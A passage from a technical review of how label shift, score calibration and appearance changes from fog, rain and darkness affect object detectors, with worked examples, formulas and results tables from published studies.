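Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given an estimate of about 0.96 for the last one. The formula predicted 0.177, and the measured value was 0.183. However, the prediction used the detection rate measured on that same set, which a developer without target labels would not have. Huang and colleagues also point out that a test set made up almost entirely of true cases gives little information about false alarms, because even a bad detector will have precision close to 1. Similarly, precision on crowded shopping streets is a poor guide to how often false detections will make a car brake on an empty road.

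### What the correction does to thresholds and mAP

Many detectors compute an independent score for each class with the sigmoid function, which turns a single logit into a number between 0 and 1. The pedestrian score then compares pedestrians with everything else, which is mostly background. To correct it for a new prevalence, one multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by a constant c:

corrected score = cs / (1 − s + cs)

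Here c is the odds that a proposal shows a pedestrian in the target, divided by the same odds in the source. In the invented scenes, c is about 4 after the match. For the crops in the earlier section, the factor was 6 because every crop that did not show a pedestrian showed a car. At rush hour, c is about 2, even though the class mix has not changed.

As with two classes of crops, the correction keeps the pedestrian boxes in the same order, so their average precision doesn't change. mAP doesn't change either, even if each class has its own c, because evaluators rank each class separately. Williams makes the equivalent argument about training, that a different class ratio in the training data shifts the log-odds by a constant, which moves the decision threshold but not the precision-recall curve.

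The correction matters when choosing the threshold. Taylor and colleagues let the user set λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being correct, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it adds p missed objects on average, which is as bad as λp false alarms. The detector should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 when λ = 4. If pedestrians become rarer and c is 1/4, an original score of 0.5 becomes 0.2, so the detector should raise its threshold on the original score from 0.2 to 0.5.

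mAP cannot help with this choice. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, show that AP is highest when the threshold is zero and the detector returns as many boxes as possible. *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes* (2016) suggests setting the threshold from the number of objects in the image, if it is known.

Softmax scores, which add up to 1 over all classes and background, can change order, as they can for crops with three or more classes. Suppose that cars become four times rarer relative to pedestrians and background:

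| Box | Pedestrian | Car | Background | Corrected pedestrian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The correction moves box A above box B because the main alternative for A was a car, and cars are now unlikely. If the original scores were calibrated and label shift holds for the proposals, including the background ones, the new order is better and average precision should rise.

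Sigmoid scores have exceptions too. If c differs between images, for example between day and night, boxes from different images can change places in the ranking. Benchmarks usually limit the number of detections per image, so raising the scores of one class can push out boxes of another. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) cites evidence that such limits put classes with few examples at a disadvantage. Corrections that depend on the box can also change the ranking. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes a recalibration by box size that can raise mAP, although it made little difference for two-stage detectors.

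### Background sampling and focal loss

All of these corrections treat scores as probabilities, but the way developers train detectors distorts the scores. Almost all proposals show background, so objects would make up a very small share of the training examples if developers used every proposal. To compensate, developers commonly discard much of the background during training or use a loss that gives easy examples less influence.

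A developer who discards background boxes from the training data creates a label shift. If training keeps every object but only a random tenth of the background boxes, the odds of an object rise tenfold. A box with a 10% chance of showing a pedestrian then gets a score of 0.53. Because the sampling is random, the correction with c = 1/10 undoes the distortion exactly. The correction is no longer exact if training keeps the background boxes that are hardest for the network to classify, because the background in training then looks different from the background in use.

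Focal loss, introduced with the one-stage detector RetinaNet, multiplies the usual loss −log s by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the score of the true class. With γ = 2, an example whose true class already scores 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, so thousands of easy background boxes no longer dominate training. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimizing this loss still leads to the best decisions, but the resulting scores don't equal the true probabilities. The paper also derives a formula that recovers the probabilities from the scores.

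With two outcomes and γ = 2, minimizing the average focal loss gives a score of only 0.70 to a box that is correct 91% of the time, and 0.30 to one that is correct 9% of the time. Multiplying the logit by about 2.7 undoes this distortion almost exactly over most of the range. Temperature scaling can therefore correct most of the effect of focal loss, which mainly rescales the logits, but it cannot correct the constant shift that background sampling adds to them.

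Measurements on real detectors partly agree with this. *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) and *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) both report that RetinaNet's scores are too low and Faster R-CNN's are too high. But post-processing affects the scores as well as the loss. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that Faster R-CNN's scores for objects are too low before post-processing and too high after it, probably because non-maximum suppression deletes many correct boxes around each object but keeps isolated false ones.

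*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that focal loss improved calibration in image classifiers. Classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss tend to be overconfident, and focal loss makes their scores less extreme.

### Calibrating a detector

The usual measure of a detector's calibration is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), given in percentage points. It averages the gap between score and precision over the score bins described in the first section, giving more weight to bins with more boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues compared ways of reducing D-ECE on COCO for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. These included isotonic regression, which uses labeled detections to learn a non-decreasing mapping from old scores to new ones, and Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training.

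| Method | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on another dataset | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

Isotonic regression removed most of the error without changing AP, as expected, since it preserves the ranking apart from ties. But when Kuzucu and colleagues fitted it on a different dataset, the scores became worse than with no calibration. Earlier comparisons had fitted the simple methods this way, which made calibration during training look better than it was.

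Kuzucu and colleagues also tested Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. The added number has the same form as the correction for prevalence. On Cityscapes, the gap between the scores and the boxes' overlap with true objects was 12.7 points with temperature scaling and 9.6 points with a version that differed only in including the added number. This fits the argument that background sampling requires shifting the logit.

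Calibration fitted on clear images transferred well to simulated fog. With the same overlap measure, isotonic regression reduced the error on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.5 to 10.0 points, close to the 9.0 it reached in clear weather. On Obj45K, a different collection of photographs, it increased the error slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2. The foggy images contain the same objects as the clear ones, so the fog result doesn't show how calibration holds up when prevalence changes. In the example with 100 and then 25 pedestrians, boxes with an average score of 0.80, well calibrated on the first set, would be correct only half of the time in the second.

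An average over all boxes can also hide poor calibration for rare classes, since most boxes in street scenes may show cars. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D detectors, therefore calculates the error for each class and then averages over the classes. A larger difficulty, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasizes, is that the usual calibration methods need labels, which developers normally lack for the new conditions.

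A developer could also count objects by adding up calibrated scores and dividing by recall, without any assumption about background errors. In the example with 0.5 pedestrian boxes per image, 0.4 are correct, so calibrated scores would add up to 0.4 per image. Dividing by the recall of 0.8 gives 0.5 pedestrians. However, the scores have to be calibrated for the target, and that calibration depends on the prevalence the developer is trying to find. EM could adjust the scores and the prevalence estimate together, but it would have to treat background as a class and assume that background looks the same as before.

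### When the weather is the label

Some papers use "label shift" for a change in the weather. *t-RAIN* (Marathe and Prabhu, 2023) trained ten standard networks to classify the DAWN photographs as rain, fog, snow or dust, then simulated label shift by making one kind of weather at a time more common in the test set. The term is correct for these classifiers because the class they predict is the weather of the whole image. For a pedestrian detector, the same change alters how the average pedestrian looks, which is class-conditional shift.

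Their method, t-RAIN, adds synthetic images of matching weather to a small training set. Averaged over the ten networks, accuracy changed by the following amounts compared with training on the small set alone:

| Weather made more common | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | +2.1 |
| Rain | −0.8 |
| Fog | +4.4 |
| Snow | +1.9 |
| Dust | +2.7 |

The abstract lists the four gains and leaves out the loss in rain. The method does not estimate class proportions or correct any scores.

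Marathe and Prabhu measured pedestrian detection separately, with a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. Its average precision on the real photographs was 82.7 in snow, 73.5 in rain, 73.3 in fog and 59.7 in dust. They take the low value in dust as a sign that dust obstructs the view most. But each kind of weather has its own photographs, and the number of pedestrians per image may differ between them. Fewer pedestrians would also lower average precision, even with the same recall and the same false boxes, so the ranking does not show how much of the difference comes from visibility.

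## Whether objects keep their appearance when weather and light change

The case for using label shift correction when the weather changes has three steps:

1. Class proportions differ between the training conditions and the new ones.
2. Objects of each class look the same in both.
3. The error rates measured on source data therefore still hold, so the developer can use them to estimate the new proportions.

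If the class proportions stay the same, there is no label shift to correct. A change in how objects look may change the classifier's error rates, and BBSE's estimate of the proportions will then usually be wrong. But BBSE would still work in fog, however different pedestrians looked, if the classifier recognized the same fraction of them as in clear weather and had the same false alarm rate.

### Counting objects by day and by night

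Comparing a sunny city with a foggy one would mix the effect of the fog with that of the city, so a fair comparison needs the same streets and cameras. In *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) come close to this for changes in light by driving one car along the same route of about 18 km by day, at dusk and at night. Annotators labeled objects of 12 classes.

| Drive | Frames | Labeled objects | Objects per frame |
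|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 23,092 | about 560,000 | 20.6 |
| Dusk | 20,246 | about 336,000 | 15.0 |
| Night | 19,705 | about 268,000 | 12.8 |

Dividing the objects by the frames gives slightly higher averages than the reported ones, but in the same order. The night drive had roughly 60% as many objects per frame as the day drive. Rößle and colleagues attribute this to ordinary city life, with more traffic and pedestrians around midday. However, they describe the relative frequencies of the classes as consistent across the three drives.

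This resembles the rush-hour example in the previous section, but the change goes the other way. Correcting for the class mix would not change the scores, while correcting for prevalence among all proposals would multiply the odds of a pedestrian by about 0.6. The evidence is limited because there was only one drive per condition, and a different evening might have given different numbers.

These counts are more trustworthy than most because the annotators drew their boxes in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with its own laser pulses and so doesn't need daylight. In many datasets, people draw the boxes on camera images and miss objects that are hard to see. They probably miss small objects first, and the average pedestrian in *DrivIng* is 0.7 meters wide, while the average car is 4.3 meters long. If annotators overlook 30% of the pedestrians and 10% of the cars at night,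 a true pedestrian share of 10% appears as 8%, and the dataset shows a label shift even though the true share hasn't changed.

Other datasets show larger changes in the class mix but don't isolate their cause. SODA10M, a driving dataset, has 20,000 labeled images with six classes (Acharya and Kanan, 2021, *2nd Place Solution for SODA10M Challenge 2021*). Researchers have cropped its objects and arranged the crops in a stream that alternates between day and night. According to *Prototype-Sample Relation Distillation* (2023), the class mix sometimes changes so drastically that a few classes are absent. But the images also come from different locations and kinds of weather (*AR-TTA*, 2023). *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection* (2022) reports a large imbalance of some classes across four parts of SODA10M. One of these parts consists of highway images, and pedestrians are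 rare on highways in any weather.

*BDD100K* (2018) could support a better comparison. It tags each image by weather (six kinds), scene (six types) and time of day (three), so one could count objects by weather within a single type of scene. However, its videos come from many places, and location also affects class proportions. Chapman, Dayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, found a significant change in these proportions between Cityscapes and the daytime part of BDD100K, which they attribute to location.

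None of these datasets isolates fog or rain. The best-controlled comparison found fewer objects at night than during the day, but in about the same proportions. Rain plausibly keeps cyclists at home, which would change the proportions.

### What fog, rain and darkness do to an image

Fog dims the light that travels from an object to the camera and adds light of its own. Sindagi, Oza and colleagues (2019), in *Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions*, give the standard model for the brightness I of a pixel:

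I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness the pixel would have without fog, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β is the density of the fog. The fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera is t.

Take a pedestrian and the wall directly behind, at nearly the same distance. Subtracting one brightness from the other cancels the term A(1 − t), which leaves

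I₁ − I₂ = t (J₁ − J₂)

The contrast between pedestrian and wall therefore shrinks by the factor e^(−βd). *Robust Onion* (2026) lists the three fog densities in Foggy Cityscapes as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 (per meter). An object keeps the following share of its contrast:

| Fog density β | At 10 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 37% | 14% |

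For example, let 0 be black and 1 white, and suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 0.2, the wall 0.5 and the fog 0.8. At 50 meters in the densest fog, the coat appears at 0.58 and the wall at 0.69. The coat is now brighter than the wall was in clear weather, and the difference between the coat and the wall has fallen from 0.30 to 0.11.

In fog, objects close to the car nearly keep their appearance, but distant ones lose contrast. About 40% of the labeled objects in *DrivIng* were more than 50 meters away, and the densest fog would reduce their contrast by more than 63%. Sindagi and colleagues criticize earlier adaptation methods for treating the whole image as equally degraded.

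If t and A are known, solving the equation for J removes the fog, but it also divides the camera's noise by t. In the densest fog, this multiplies the noise by 2.7 at 50 meters and by 7.4 at 100 meters. Sindagi and colleagues found that removing haze or rain from the images with existing methods improved detection only minimally. Simulated fog may be easier to remove, because the simulation fades a photograph's noise along with the scene, while a real camera adds its noise after the fog has faded the scene.

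For rain, Sindagi and colleagues use the model I = J + R, where I is the rainy image, J is the clean image and R is the added rain streaks. Streaks can cover edges or create new ones, but they don't necessarily reduce contrast steadily with distance. The model leaves out drops on the lens and headlights reflected by wet roads.

No comparably simple formula describes how darkness changes an object's appearance. Night images in BDD100K are much darker, with harsh bright lights and a low dynamic range, according to *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026). The change also depends on what the object is doing. A parked car may look like a dark shape and an oncoming one like two bright lights.

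All three conditions change p(x|y), so the label shift assumption is false for pixels. A developer also needs to know how much this affects a detector.

### Accuracy lost to appearance alone

Foggy Cityscapes suits this question because its images differ from the clear Cityscapes images only in the added fog, so any loss of accuracy must come from the change in appearance.

Chapman and colleagues list results from earlier work for two versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on clear images and one on foggy images, both tested at all three fog densities. The figures are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the last column divides the first result by the second.

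| Class | Trained on clear images | Trained on foggy images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 30.9 | 42.4 | 73% |
| Person | 27.9 | 41.2 | 68% |
| Car | 40.4 | 61.6 | 66% |
| Bus | 23.2 | 56.6 | 41% |
| Truck | 12.1 | 32.6 | 37% |
| Train | 10.1 | 49.0 | 21% |
| Mean of all eight classes | 24.8 | 46.3 | 54% |

The detector trained on clear images loses almost half of the attainable mAP, although no label has changed. The loss is probably larger for trains partly because the detector saw so few of them. *CAT* (Kennerley, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts 168 trains in Cityscapes, compared with 26,963 cars. In the densest fog alone, it reports 18.4 mAP for the detector trained on clear images and 43.5 for the one trained on fog.

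These gaps measure only the performance lost by not training in fog. Both detectors receive the same foggy images, so both lack the visual information that the fog destroyed. The total loss relative to clear weather is therefore probably larger.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the detector. Kennerley and colleagues also list scores of 28.2 and 28.5 in the densest fog for two other detectors trained on clear images, FCOS and Deformable DETR, about ten points above Faster R-CNN. For RF-DETR, the recent detector that Abedi and colleagues tested, training on labeled foggy images would have added only 4.7 points. A better detector can therefore bring the assumption of unchanged error rates closer to true, even though the fog changes the pixels just as much.

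For darkness there is no equally clean test among these benchmarks. Chapman and colleagues also applied a Cityscapes detector to BDD100K, where the place and the camera differ as well:

| Target images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on target images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, day | 20.6 | 51.7 | 40% |
| BDD100K, night | 3.8 | 32.7 | 12% |

The new place and camera affect both rows, so the further drop at night suggests that darkness considerably lowers mAP. The comparison is rough because class proportions may also differ between day and night, and mAP depends on how common each class is.

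Training on night images may remove much of the problem. *WILDS* (2020) describes a network that predicts which of nine kinds of object are present in a BDD100K image, without drawing boxes. About half of its training images were taken in daytime, and it did slightly better on non-daytime images than on a mixture of both. This may not carry over to detectors, because *WILDS* also cites earlier results in which detection was worse on non-daytime images.

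### Error rates at a fixed threshold

A fall in mAP doesn't show how recall and false alarms change at the threshold a developer uses. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) measured this in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. They applied 17 kinds of degradation, including blur, noise, simulated weather and compression, to labeled COCO images. They then ran one small person detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on the images without changing it, and recorded recall, false alarms and precision at every threshold.

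The resulting curves differed by 0.13 on average between conditions (on a scale where recall and precision run from 0 to 1). Within one condition, they differed by only 0.009 between the training, validation and test images. The differences between conditions are therefore far too large to be sampling noise. For 15 of the 17 degradations, the curves moved further from those for undamaged images as severity increased.

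The threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also changed. Becker and colleagues found that it was about 0.27 for undamaged images and about 0.05 for coarsely pixelated ones. Pixelation isn't weather, so the best threshold would vary less than this on the road.

If a developer measures error rates once for fog and once for rain, the name of the condition may not be enough to determine which rates apply later. Becker and colleagues found that degradations from different families could produce nearly the same curves, and that being in the same family barely predicted similar behavior.

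With a single class, multiplying the odds by a constant has the same effect as moving the threshold, so the experiment also gives a rough upper limit on how much score correction could help. One threshold chosen on undamaged images gave an average F1 of 0.641 over the 18 conditions, and the best possible threshold for each condition gave 0.662. Even the best constant for each condition could therefore have added only about two points. Most of the loss must come from people whom the detector no longer separates from the background.

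### How changed error rates distort the estimate

The estimator in BBSE uses the old error rates, so one can calculate what happens when they are out of date. Let r be the share of pedestrian crops that the classifier calls "pedestrian" in the source, and f the share of car crops that it calls "pedestrian". In fog these rates become r′ and f′. If q is the true share of pedestrians, the classifier now calls r′q + f′(1 − q) of the crops "pedestrian". The developer puts this number into the usual formula and gets

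q̂ = (r′q + f′(1 − q) − f) / (r − f)

Subtracting the true share gives the error:

q̂ − q = [(r′ − r)q + (f′ − f)(1 − q)] / (r − f)

In the running example, the recall r is 0.8, the false-positive rate f is 0.1, and 10% of the source crops show pedestrians. Suppose fog lowers the recall to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The classifier then calls 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 14% of the crops "pedestrian", and the estimated pedestrian share is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.7 = 5.7%, although the true share is still 10%. The pedestrian weight is then 0.57 instead of 1, and the car weight is 1.05, so the correction lowers a pedestrian score of 0.50 to 0.35.

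The correction makes the original problem worse. Fog causes the classifier to miss more pedestrians, so the estimated share of pedestrians is too low, and the correction then lowers pedestrian scores further. With a threshold of 0.5, a crop now needs a score of 0.65 before correction to count as a pedestrian.

Other changes in the error rates have different effects. The last column assumes that the true share is still 10% and that the developer sets negative weights to zero.

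| Recall in fog | False alarm rate in fog | Estimate if 10% are pedestrians | Estimate if 40% are pedestrians | Score of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 10% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.7% | 23% | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.7% | 19% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 14% | 43% | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.133 | 10% | 26% | 0.50 |

The false alarm rate matters most when pedestrians are rare. At a true share of 10%, a one-point change in that rate moves the estimate nine times as far as a one-point change in recall, because there are nine times as many cars as pedestrians. If fog makes the classifier less likely to label any crop a pedestrian, both rates fall, and the estimate can drop below zero even though 10% of the crops still show pedestrians.

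In the last row the two changes cancel out, so the estimate is exactly right even though the classifier has become much worse. If the pedestrian share then rises to 40%, the same classifier gives an estimate of 26%, so one correct estimate doesn't prove that the method works.

More unlabeled crops don't help, because the error formula contains no sample size. EM doesn't help in this example either, because it also uses the old error rates and gives the same 5.7%. Averaging the uncorrected scores gives 8.7%, which is closer to the true value, mostly because this average changes less when the share of "pedestrian" predictions changes.

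The estimated class mix may be more robust for whole images than for crops. If fog reduces the recall of every class by the same factor and leaves the other rates unchanged, the estimated count of each class falls by that factor and the ratios between classes stay correct. In the Foggy Cityscapes results above, cars and people kept nearly the same share of their average precision, 66% and 68%, while buses kept 41% and trains 21%. Average precision is not recall, but these results hint that the estimated ratio of cars to people might stay roughly correct in such fog, while buses and trains would be undercounted relative to them. The estimated number of objects, which the correction for prevalence requires, would be too low in any case.

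### Estimators under each kind of shift

González and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption behind an estimator fails. They used Amazon product reviews instead of images and estimated the share that were positive. They trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model, on 5,000 reviews and applied it to samples of 500.

González and colleagues changed the inputs by varying the mix of book and electronics reviews. A classifier trained on electronics reviews and applied to book reviews is somewhat like a pedestrian classifier in fog, because the classes are the same but the features that indicate them differ. González and colleagues call this covariate shift, and it is also class-conditional shift, since positive book reviews contain different words from positive electronics reviews.

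The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points for four of their six methods. In all but the first row, half of the training reviews were positive.

| What changes | Counting predictions | Inverting the confusion matrix | Averaging scores | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews, by 50 points | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| All reviews, from electronics to books | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
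| Share of books rises by 50 points, and positive reviews from 50% to 75% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| All reviews, from electronics to books, and positive reviews from 50% to 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

EM is the best of the four methods under label shift and the worst when only the kind of product changes. In the second case, the true share of positive reviews is still 50%, but EM is wrong by 20 points on average because it treats the change in wording as a change in proportions. Averaging the scores does best there, as the theory of covariate shift predicts, though assuming the old proportions would have given no error.

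In the third row, where the inputs changed only partly and the proportions changed as well, two label shift methods, EM and the confusion matrix, still did far better than the methods without an adjustment. A fleet that has already recorded some foggy images may be closer to this case. With a complete change of product and new proportions, every method was wrong by more than 20 points, while keeping the old share of 50% would have given an error of only 25 points.

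In another experiment, González and colleagues changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only those from one product category. This changed what positive reviews looked like as a group but left negative reviews the same. In object detection, the equivalent would be pedestrians becoming mostly distant figures while cars look the same. The methods that adjust for label shift did worse, and González and colleagues conclude that the adjustment "can become detrimental". Simple counting and averaging did better, but only because two errors partly canceled. They point out that the problem would become ordinary label shift again if the hidden subgroups could be observed and each treated as a class.

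One study simulated concept shift by changing the number of stars that makes a review positive. All methods did worse as the definitions of "positive" became more different, which is unsurprising because the change can't be detected from unlabeled reviews.

The experiments use text and a linear classifier, so the size of these errors doesn't apply to street scenes. But the formula in the previous part predicts the same pattern for any classifier whose error rates change.

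### Whether the same image still gets the same label

If label shift does not hold in fog, covariate shift might seem to fit instead. Deshmukh and colleagues list the change from clear to foggy weather as an example of covariate shift, and Chen and colleagues also assume in their feature alignment that p(y|x) stays the same.

The best argument for this is that a clear enough image determines the label in any weather. A crop that shows a head, two arms and two legs shows a pedestrian in sunshine, at dusk and in fog. Fog makes such crops rarer, so p(x) changes, but the probability that they show a pedestrian stays close to 1. The argument is convincing for nearby objects, which keep most of their contrast.

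It is much less convincing for crops that have lost their detail. Suppose again that 10% of all crops show pedestrians, in clear weather and in fog alike. In clear weather, 2% of pedestrian crops and 0.1% of car crops are faint gray smudges. In fog, these shares rise to 30% and 20%. The probability that a smudge shows a pedestrian is then

in clear weather: (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.69

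in fog: (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14

A cropped image can show the same smudge, pixel for pixel, in clear weather and in fog, while the class proportions also stay the same. The covariate shift assumption fails here because the smudge is good evidence of a pedestrian in clear weather but weak evidence in fog. The label shift assumption also fails, because the share of crops showing such smudges has changed within each class.

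The argument from clear images therefore works mainly where scores need little correction. For ambiguous crops, where correction matters, fog can change p(y|x) itself.

The covariate shift assumption can still hold if the input is the whole image. The rest of the scene usually shows that it is foggy, and the probability given both the smudge and the fog can stay at 0.14 from one foggy day to the next. But a detector trained only in clear weather has no examples from which to learn that probability. The assumption then holds but does not help the detector, as in Tasche's argument about non-overlapping distributions, discussed earlier. It becomes useful once the source contains labeled foggy images, provided that the new fog is about as dense and the streets have a similar mix of objects.

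Even where the true p(y|x) stays the same, a detector's scores can be wrong for inputs that were rare in training. Results on Foggy Cityscapes are consistent with this. Training on foggy images nearly doubled mAP on the same test images with the same labels, so the clear-weather detector had evidently not learned to score foggy images correctly.

The answer also depends on what the label means. If y records what is physically on the road, a pedestrian hidden by fog is still labeled, even though the image may contain almost no evidence of that person. Foggy Cityscapes has such labels because it reuses the boxes from the clear images. The night labels in *DrivIng* are close to this because its annotators worked from lidar.

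If y instead records what an annotator can see in the camera image, the covariate shift assumption is easier to defend. The annotator works only from the pixels and will probably label similar images similarly in any weather or light. A hidden pedestrian gets no box, so p(y|x) stays stable because the labels leave out the people for whom it would have changed. Those people are also missing from the test results. Suppose fog hides 20 of 100 pedestrians from both the annotators and the detector, and the detector finds 60 of the other 80. Its recall is 75% measured against the annotators' labels, but 60% measured against all the pedestrians on the road.

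## Assumptions that let class proportions and appearance change together

On a foggy evening, the share of pedestrians on a street may change together with their appearance, and neither label shift nor covariate shift describes this well. Researchers have therefore proposed assumptions that are weaker than label shift but still permit a correction:

- *Relaxed label shift*: class proportions can change by any amount, while p(x|y) changes only a little.
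- *Generalized label shift*: p(x|y) can change a lot, but there are features g(x) whose distribution within each class, p(g|y), stays the same.
- *Stability given the conditions*: p(x|y, z) stays the same, where z is a known condition such as the weather or the time of day. Pedestrians at night look like other pedestrians at night, though not like pedestrians by day.

### A small change in appearance

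*RLSbench* defines relaxed label shift by limiting the distance D between the source and target distributions of each class:

max_y D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. The crops that a classifier labels "pedestrian" form one such set, so the classifier's recall r and false alarm rate f can each change by at most ε. By the error formula in the previous section, the BBSE estimate of the pedestrian share is off by at most ε/(r − f). With a recall of 0.8, a false alarm rate of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the estimate can be off by up to about 7 percentage points.

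For fog, this limit is useless if one measures the distance on whole images, because foggy and clear images hardly overlap and ε is close to 1. *RLSbench* also concedes that small distances of this kind are hard to verify with limited data, and relies instead on natural differences between existing datasets. The limit is more informative for the classifier's predictions alone. When fog lowers recall from 0.8 to 0.5, ε is 0.3 and the error can be at most 43 points. (In the running example, it was 17 points when 40% of the crops showed pedestrians.)

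EM has a similar guarantee. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the one EM computes, and proves that with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ)

C e² ≤ h² + (k log(n/k) + ξ)/n

Here e is the sum of the absolute errors in the class proportions, n is the number of target crops, k is the number of classes, and C is a constant that depends on how distinguishable the classes are. The term h is the largest Hellinger distance between the assumed and true distributions of any class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

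If EM receives only yes-or-no predictions and recall falls from 0.8 to 0.5, h² is about 0.05. With 1,000 crops, the last term is about 0.01 (leaving out ξ), so the change in appearance dominates the bound and more crops would hardly lower it. This is consistent with the product review results in the previous section, where EM's estimate was off by 20 points after a complete change of product.

Lecestre also considers target data in which a share λ of the crops belongs to none of the classes, such as crops of animals. The bound then has λ in place of h², and it holds whatever the stray crops look like. But the bound on e falls only with the square root of λ, so reducing the stray crops from 4% to 1% roughly halves it when n is large.

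*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that label shift holds between the target and most of several source datasets, but not for an unidentified minority. The method starts from a rough estimate of the target class proportions and measures, for each source dataset, how much a new estimate would improve the fit to the target. It then discards a fixed share of the datasets, chosen so that the results from the rest agree as closely as possible, and updates the estimate using only the datasets it kept. The error that the bad datasets still cause is roughly proportional to √(ε/n), where ε is now the share of bad datasets and n is the number of examples in each dataset.

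The method would suit a developer with recordings from forty cities, including a few made with a faulty camera. It would not help on the first foggy day, because pedestrians would look different from those in most of the source datasets. The method might then discard the few foggy recordings that match the target.

### Features that stay stable within each class

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, require stability only for the features:

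p(g(x)|y) = q(g(x)|y) for every class y

One example is handwritten digits from two collections. The images look different, but the contours of a 7 might be roughly the same in both. Similarly, a pedestrian's clothes look darker at night, but the outline may keep its shape.

If g returns the image itself, the definition becomes ordinary label shift. If g returns the same number for every image, the definition holds trivially, but the features are useless. A perfect classifier also satisfies it, because its output for a pedestrian is always "pedestrian". If g(x) is the class predicted by an imperfect classifier, the assumption requires that the confusion matrix stay the same, which is all that BBSE needs.

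Fog can still break the assumption. In the previous section's example, gray smudges made up a much larger share of pedestrian crops in fog than in clear weather. Any feature that distinguishes smudges from crops with a visible outline will therefore have a different distribution among pedestrians in fog. A feature with the same distribution in both conditions would have to leave out that distinction, and with it much of the information that helps a detector recognize pedestrians in clear weather.

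When generalized label shift does hold, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the source and target errors add up to at most twice the error rate of the worst class. In the running example, the classifier misses 20% of pedestrians and misclassifies 10% of cars, so the limit is 0.4. Pedestrians make up 10% of the source and 40% of the target, so the actual errors are 0.11 and 0.14, which add up to 0.25.

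### Why aligning all features at once fails

The alignment methods described earlier, such as Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, are designed to make the overall distribution of features equal, p(g) = q(g), without regard to class. When class proportions differ, equal feature distributions force the classifier to make errors.

Suppose the features are perfectly aligned, and let a be the share of crops that the classifier calls "pedestrian". The classifier sees only the features, so a is the same in source and target. In the source 10% of the crops show pedestrians. The predicted share can differ from the true one only through misclassified crops, and each of these changes the count by at most one, so

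source error ≥ |a − 0.1|

target error ≥ |a − 0.4|

The two right-hand sides add up to at least 0.3 for any a, because the distances from any point to 0.1 and to 0.4 add up to at least the distance between those two numbers. A classifier that makes no errors in the source must therefore misclassify at least 30% of the target crops. The mediocre classifier above, whose errors add up to 0.25, has a lower total error than any classifier that uses perfectly aligned features.

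With more than two classes, the minimum is half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. If alignment is imperfect and the feature distributions have a total variation distance d, the two predicted shares can differ by up to d. With 10% and 40% pedestrians, the minimum then falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − d. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a similar bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the same proportions and perfect alignment, their bound is below 0.05, much weaker than the 0.3 from the simpler argument.

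Aligning the features within each class as well as overall doesn't help. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that when class proportions differ between source and target, no features can have both the same overall distribution and the same distribution within each class in the two domains, provided that the class distributions are linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others). For example, if pedestrians make up 10% of objects in the source and 40% in the target, and the rest are cars, the overall feature distributions are 0.1A + 0.9B and 0.4A + 0.6B, where A is the distribution for pedestrians and B the one for cars. The difference is 0.3(A − B), which is zero only if pedestrians and cars have identically distributed features.

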